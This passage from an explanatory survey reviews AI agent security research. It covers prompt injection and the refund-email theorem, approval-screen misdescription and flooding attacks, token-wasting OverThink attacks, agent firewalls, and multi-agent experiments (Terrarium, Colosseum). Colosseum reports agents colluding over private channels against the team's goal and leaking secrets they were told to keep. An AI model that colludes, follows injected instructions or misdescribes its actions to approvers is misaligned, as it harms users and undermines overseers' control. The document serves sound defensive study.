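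| Model | Out-of-scope action, no history | Out-of-scope action, with history | Leak, no stated boundary | Leak, stated boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65% | 12% |

History helped all three models without making them noticeably more likely to refuse authorised work. It could also help an attacker who shapes the early exchanges and then gradually asks for more.

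The leaks look easier to fix. One sentence from the user setting a boundary eliminated them in two of the three models, which suggests that much of the problem came from unclear delegation. A policy engine could enforce the same boundary in code. But users often delegate casually, and somebody has to think of the boundary before a leak occurs.

### The theorem and what it assumes

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give their argument a mathematical form in an appendix. Take two possible states of the world. In *w*⁺ an action is appropriate, and in *w*⁻ an attacker has made it look appropriate when it isn't. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same thing in both, including its history and the results of any checks. Let *p* be the probability that it acts on that observation. Since it can't tell the states apart, *p* is the same in both, and therefore:

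P(execute the attack in *w*⁻) + P(block the legitimate action in *w*⁺) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

If an agent acts on the refund email 30% of the time, it pays a forged request 30% of the time and refuses a genuine one 70% of the time. If it is more cautious and acts only 10% of the time, those figures become 10% and 90%. At least one of the two errors always has a probability of 50% or more. An agent that always responds to the same information in the same way gets one of the two cases wrong every time.

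The conclusion follows directly from the assumption that the two states look identical to the agent. The theorem does not establish that such a pair exists in every deployment, or how common such pairs are. If the agent has a trusted way to check whether the department head approved the refund, the two states no longer look identical and the theorem does not apply to them. The claim in the paper's title, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, also requires that attackers can keep finding statements the agent cannot check. That is plausible for an agent that deals with the open web, but much less so for one that pays refunds from a fixed list of approvals.

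The theorem also allows for one error being worse than the other. Suppose that one in a hundred refund emails is forged, that paying a forged one costs $500, and that refusing a genuine one costs $20 in delay. Always paying then costs an average of $5 per email, and always refusing costs $19.80. If a forged refund cost $5,000 instead, always paying would cost $50 and refusing would be better. Attackers would also soon notice an agent that always paid, and the share of forgeries would rise. This is a good reason to cap what an agent can do on an unverified claim. OpenAI compares agents to customer service workers, whose software limits the refunds they can give because some customers will lie to them.

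Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write that isolating the agent from external content would block the refund even when the approval is real. That claim seems too strong for CaMeL, whose program could include a branch that issues the refund if the email reports an approval. But a forged approval would trigger the same branch, so the trade-off remains. With CaMeL, though, the forgery can only trigger steps already in the plan.

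Conseca appears to face the same trade-off, though this is an inference from its design, not a published result. Its policy model is not given the text of emails, so the rule on refunds is set without information about any approval. A permissive policy lets a forged approval through, while a strict one blocks a genuine approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe contextual security as only an early step. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues add that a policy written by a language model is not guaranteed to match what the user intended. They also concede that strict separation may be too restrictive for many tasks, which narrows the disagreement between the two sides.

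### Giving the agent something to check

Both sides have reason to want better verification, since it can reduce both errors at once. The obvious method is to ask the user, but this works only if the user sees what the agent is actually about to do. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) studied approval screens where the agent describes its own action, so a compromised agent can misdescribe it. Showing the actual operation on a trusted display cut these attacks' success rate from 54% to 3% when the approver compared the display with the task. Flooding a simulated human approver with requests still worked 45% to 60% of the time.

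Software could do some of the checking instead. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes a proof that links a particular agent to a specific request, its context and the policy that permits it. A payment system could require this proof and ignore any claims in the email. The proposal is still a hypothesis with a proof of concept.

Signed messages would be a more modest improvement. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues suggest that instructions from an authenticated source could justify looser restrictions, within limits set by a policy. They caution that authentication shows where a message came from, not whether it is safe or correct. A signature could prove that the refund approval came from the department head's account, but an attacker might have taken over the account or misled the department head.

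## The research agenda at UMass Amherst

In the thread about his keynote, Bagdasarian also listed four problems for future work: how to design new interactions between people and agents, which datasets would speed up progress, how to know what is socially appropriate, and "who is right?" when several agents interact. His group has worked extensively on evaluation and multi-agent systems, somewhat less on norms, and hardly at all on interaction design.

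Bagdasarian does much of his research on single agents with Amir Houmansadr, with whom he co-leads the UMass AI Security Lab. He also co-leads the university's AI Safety Initiative with Shlomo Zilberstein, a co-author of the main multi-agent papers. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, funds a joint project by Bagdasarian and Zilberstein. According to the philanthropy's profile *Eugene Bagdasarian*, the project aims to develop a method for AI agents to judge how trustworthy other agents are and adjust their own behaviour.

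Few of the group's papers address whether a rule about appropriate information flow would catch the problem they cover. For most of them, the answer has to be inferred from how the attack works.

### Interaction design

The research list on Bagdasarian's home page covers agents, attacks on language models, privacy and multimodal security, but has no heading for how people should supervise an agent. Supervision matters for his own systems, because both AirGapAgent and Conseca may need to ask the user for approval. Researchers still need to find out how many of these requests real users will read before they start approving everything.

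The group has studied how websites can limit access by AI agents. Agents can overload a site or copy its content in bulk, and many can now solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes text puzzles that a language model must reason through before it can enter the site. The extra computation is barely noticeable for one visitor but adds up for someone sending millions of requests. Solving the puzzles took up to 9.2 times as much computation as generating them.

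On a test website, an agent passed all the gates in two to five minutes, while human participants took 11 minutes and solved only some of them. This makes it impractical for a scraper to hire cheap labour to solve them, which was one of the aims. But a site that also serves people would need another way to let them in, and CAPTCHAs no longer reliably distinguish people from agents.

A rule about information flow would do little to protect such a site, because each request for a public page is appropriate by itself and the harm comes from the number of requests.

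### Evaluation

Much of the group's work on single agents concerns problems that testing the final answer would miss. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that research a topic by browsing the web, visiting 70 to 140 domains per query. Some people run these agents on their own computers for privacy. But without protections such as a VPN, an internet provider or an employer's firewall can see which domains the agent visits and when, though it can't read the prompt or the pages.

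The researchers built a dataset of prompts and the browsing records they produced, then had a language model infer the prompts behind new records. It recovered over 73% of the prompts' content, by a similarity measure the researchers designed. It could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits of an invented user from several of that user's sessions. Decoy searches and limits on which sites the agent visits made the attacks 29% less effective on average.

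Contextual integrity describes this leak well. If someone asks about reproductive health, the internet provider learns of it, though no norm permits that flow. But a policy like Conseca's, which checks one action at a time, would probably allow every visit, because looking up a clinic is part of the task. A rule would have to cover the whole browsing session to catch the leak.

Other attacks need not disclose anything. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Users often can't see these steps, but the application's developer pays for them by the token, a word or part of a word. If a model reads a web page or code repository that an attacker controls, the attacker can make the model reason for much longer and still answer correctly, so the user has nothing to complain about.

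The researchers tested nine models on three sets of questions. The largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, from about 160 to 7,440, for OpenAI's o1 on questions about short passages. Its accuracy stayed at 100%. The smallest increase was about a third, for DeepSeek-R1 on a task that required assigning people to teams. The attack also increased coding agents' reasoning by up to 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode. The resulting code still passed all its tests.

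A rule about disclosure would miss this attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's broader version of contextual integrity could classify it as a request from someone without authority, but a policy engine checks tool calls, and a model can waste tokens without making any. The coding agents did create extra files, which a strict policy might block. A cap on reasoning tokens seems like a more direct remedy.

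Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, looked for a subtler effect. They asked whether persuading an agent about one subject changes how it later works on another. The agent stated its position on a controversial claim, then read either an argument for the opposite position or some neutral text. Next it did an unrelated coding or web research task. In a third condition, it received no extra text. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, with these average results:

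| Measure | No extra text | Neutral text | Persuasive argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web research time | 83.1 s | 61.5 s | 95.9 s |
| Domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding time | 21.4 s | 51.0 s | 25.2 s |

Agents that read the persuasive argument spent 56% longer on web research and covered 16.3% more domains than agents that read neutral text. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to persuasion, but they also note that agents that read the argument behaved much like agents that read nothing extra. The neutral text may therefore explain much of the gap. Web activity also rose whether or not the argument had changed the agent's stated position, and agents that were easier to persuade did not show reliably larger effects. The experiment is decent evidence that earlier conversation affects later work, but it only weakly supports persuasion as the cause.

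Whatever the cause, information-flow rules seem poorly suited to detecting it, because the agent discloses nothing unusual and only changes how many ordinary searches it runs.

### Social norms

AirGapAgent relied on a language model's own sense of what is appropriate, guided by a short directive. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, a paper that Bagdasarian co-wrote, derive more detailed rules from examples. They consider an assistant that deals with a company's agent on the user's behalf, for instance to plan a trip, and they place two filters around the assistant:

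- The *language converter* turns each incoming message into a fixed set of fields, such as price per night and star rating. Ordinary code checks the values and replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", which leaves no room for a sales pitch or a hidden instruction.
- The *data abstraction* filter makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it. A home address becomes "the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult". This filter never receives the other agent's messages.

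A language model writes the rules for each domain in advance. It learns the permitted fields from ordinary conversations. It learns how much detail to share by comparing ordinary conversations with others in which the outside agent tries to extract too much. The design therefore uses data-instruction separation for incoming messages and contextual integrity for the user's data, the two approaches that compete elsewhere in the field.

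Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls with 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the firewalls cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 84.7% to 10.2%, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant's behaviour from 60.4% to 3.4%. The quality of the assistant's plans mostly held steady or improved.

On a subset of the travel attacks, privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against an adapted AirGapAgent and 5.5% against the firewalls. AirGapAgent either shares a piece of data in full or withholds it, so it gives an exact detail where a rough one would be enough. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AirGapAgent, which had already done badly with vague task descriptions and here had to select data for an entire trip, including activities, restaurants and insurance.

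It is harder to tell whether the learned rules are the right norms. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that examples record what users and assistants did, which may differ from what users would endorse on reflection. They suggest refining the rules through human review and user feedback, which again raises questions of interaction design.

They also identify harms that their filters can't catch. About three quarters of the remaining security failures involved steering the user's preferences, mostly by offering insurance products that were valid but didn't match the user's needs. A dishonest company could also enter a false price in the correct field, and a rule about appropriate flow would let it through because travel companies are supposed to send prices.

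### Disputes between agents

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a test environment for agents that work together. The agents communicate through blackboards, shared message logs used since the early days of multi-agent systems. An experimenter can read all the messages, introduce attacks and choose which agents share a blackboard. Each agent has private information, such as its user's preferred meeting times, but the environment scores the team's decisions jointly. A fall in that score measures the damage from an attack.

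Most of the attacks targeted ten GPT-4.1 mini agents that were scheduling meetings. An attacker extracted another agent's private information with 100% accuracy, even though that agent had instructions to keep it secret. Flooding the agents with text caused an error in all 30 runs. Disrupting the schedule was harder. Three rounds of poisoned messages lowered the score only from 81.8 to 79.1 out of 100, and a single hostile agent barely changed the score.

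A flow rule applies to the leak, and software could enforce it by withholding the secret from any agent that doesn't need it. Flooding is again a problem of volume. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents another framework for testing multi-agent security, calls Terrarium the closest comparable system but notes that it supports only blackboard communication.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, used Terrarium to study collusion, in which some members of a team coordinate to pursue a goal that conflicts with the shared one. The agents assigned software tickets, managed hospital patients and supplies, or scheduled meetings. Let *F* be the team's joint score. A coalition of two or more agents is Δ-collusive, for some Δ greater than zero, if:

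*F*(*x*⁰) − *F*(*x*′) ≥ Δ

Here *x*⁰ is the set of choices the team makes in normal operation, and *x*′ combines the coalition's actual choices with baseline choices for everyone else. The researchers also allow for partial disloyalty by modelling an agent as maximising (1 − λ)*F* + λ*C*, where *C* is the coalition's hidden goal. A loyal agent has λ = 0, and an agent that ignores the team's task has λ = 1. Collusion is *unprompted* if the agents' instructions correspond to λ = 0 but their behaviour suggests a higher value.

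A drop in the joint score could also mean that two agents chose badly, so Colosseum also measures who benefits. An agent's *regret* is the reward it missed by not making its best choice, given what the others did. *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. If coalition members miss 2 points on average and the others miss 5, the advantage is 3. A language model also reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

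In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel but no suggestion that they should collude. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, and Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude. This conclusion seems too strong, since chance alone would produce an increase in about half of the models. In the paper's statistical tests, the average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no detectable effect on actions.

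The collusion rating did rise reliably, by 0.51 points. But one of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion reads like ordinary teamwork, since the agent just claims a task and proposes to avoid duplicates. The researchers also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. Coalition advantage did increase in a longer test of GPT-4.1 mini, but the researchers chose that model because it had already shown a large effect, and they treat the result as exploratory.

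Agents told to maximise the coalition's reward colluded more clearly. Coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion rating rose by at least a point in the same number. In a separate test, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team, which cut the average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4.

A flow rule could have a similar effect by requiring agents to discuss the division of work where everyone can see, but it would miss agents that favour each other without discussing it. Permissions that depend on an agent's role might help more in the hospital task, where coalitions achieved their goals more reliably when they included the agent in charge of supplies.

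Neither system determines who is right when agents disagree, because the experimenter defines the joint score in advance. In one Colosseum experiment, agents accepted false claims about a colleague's availability in 8 of 40 cases, but in none when they also received a reliable record of it. Agents that represent different people may have no common goal and no record they all trust. The project funded by Schmidt Sciences is more relevant there, since an agent that can't check a claim may still be able to judge its source. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave open how norms should combine when one assistant deals with travel, insurance and healthcare agents at the same time.
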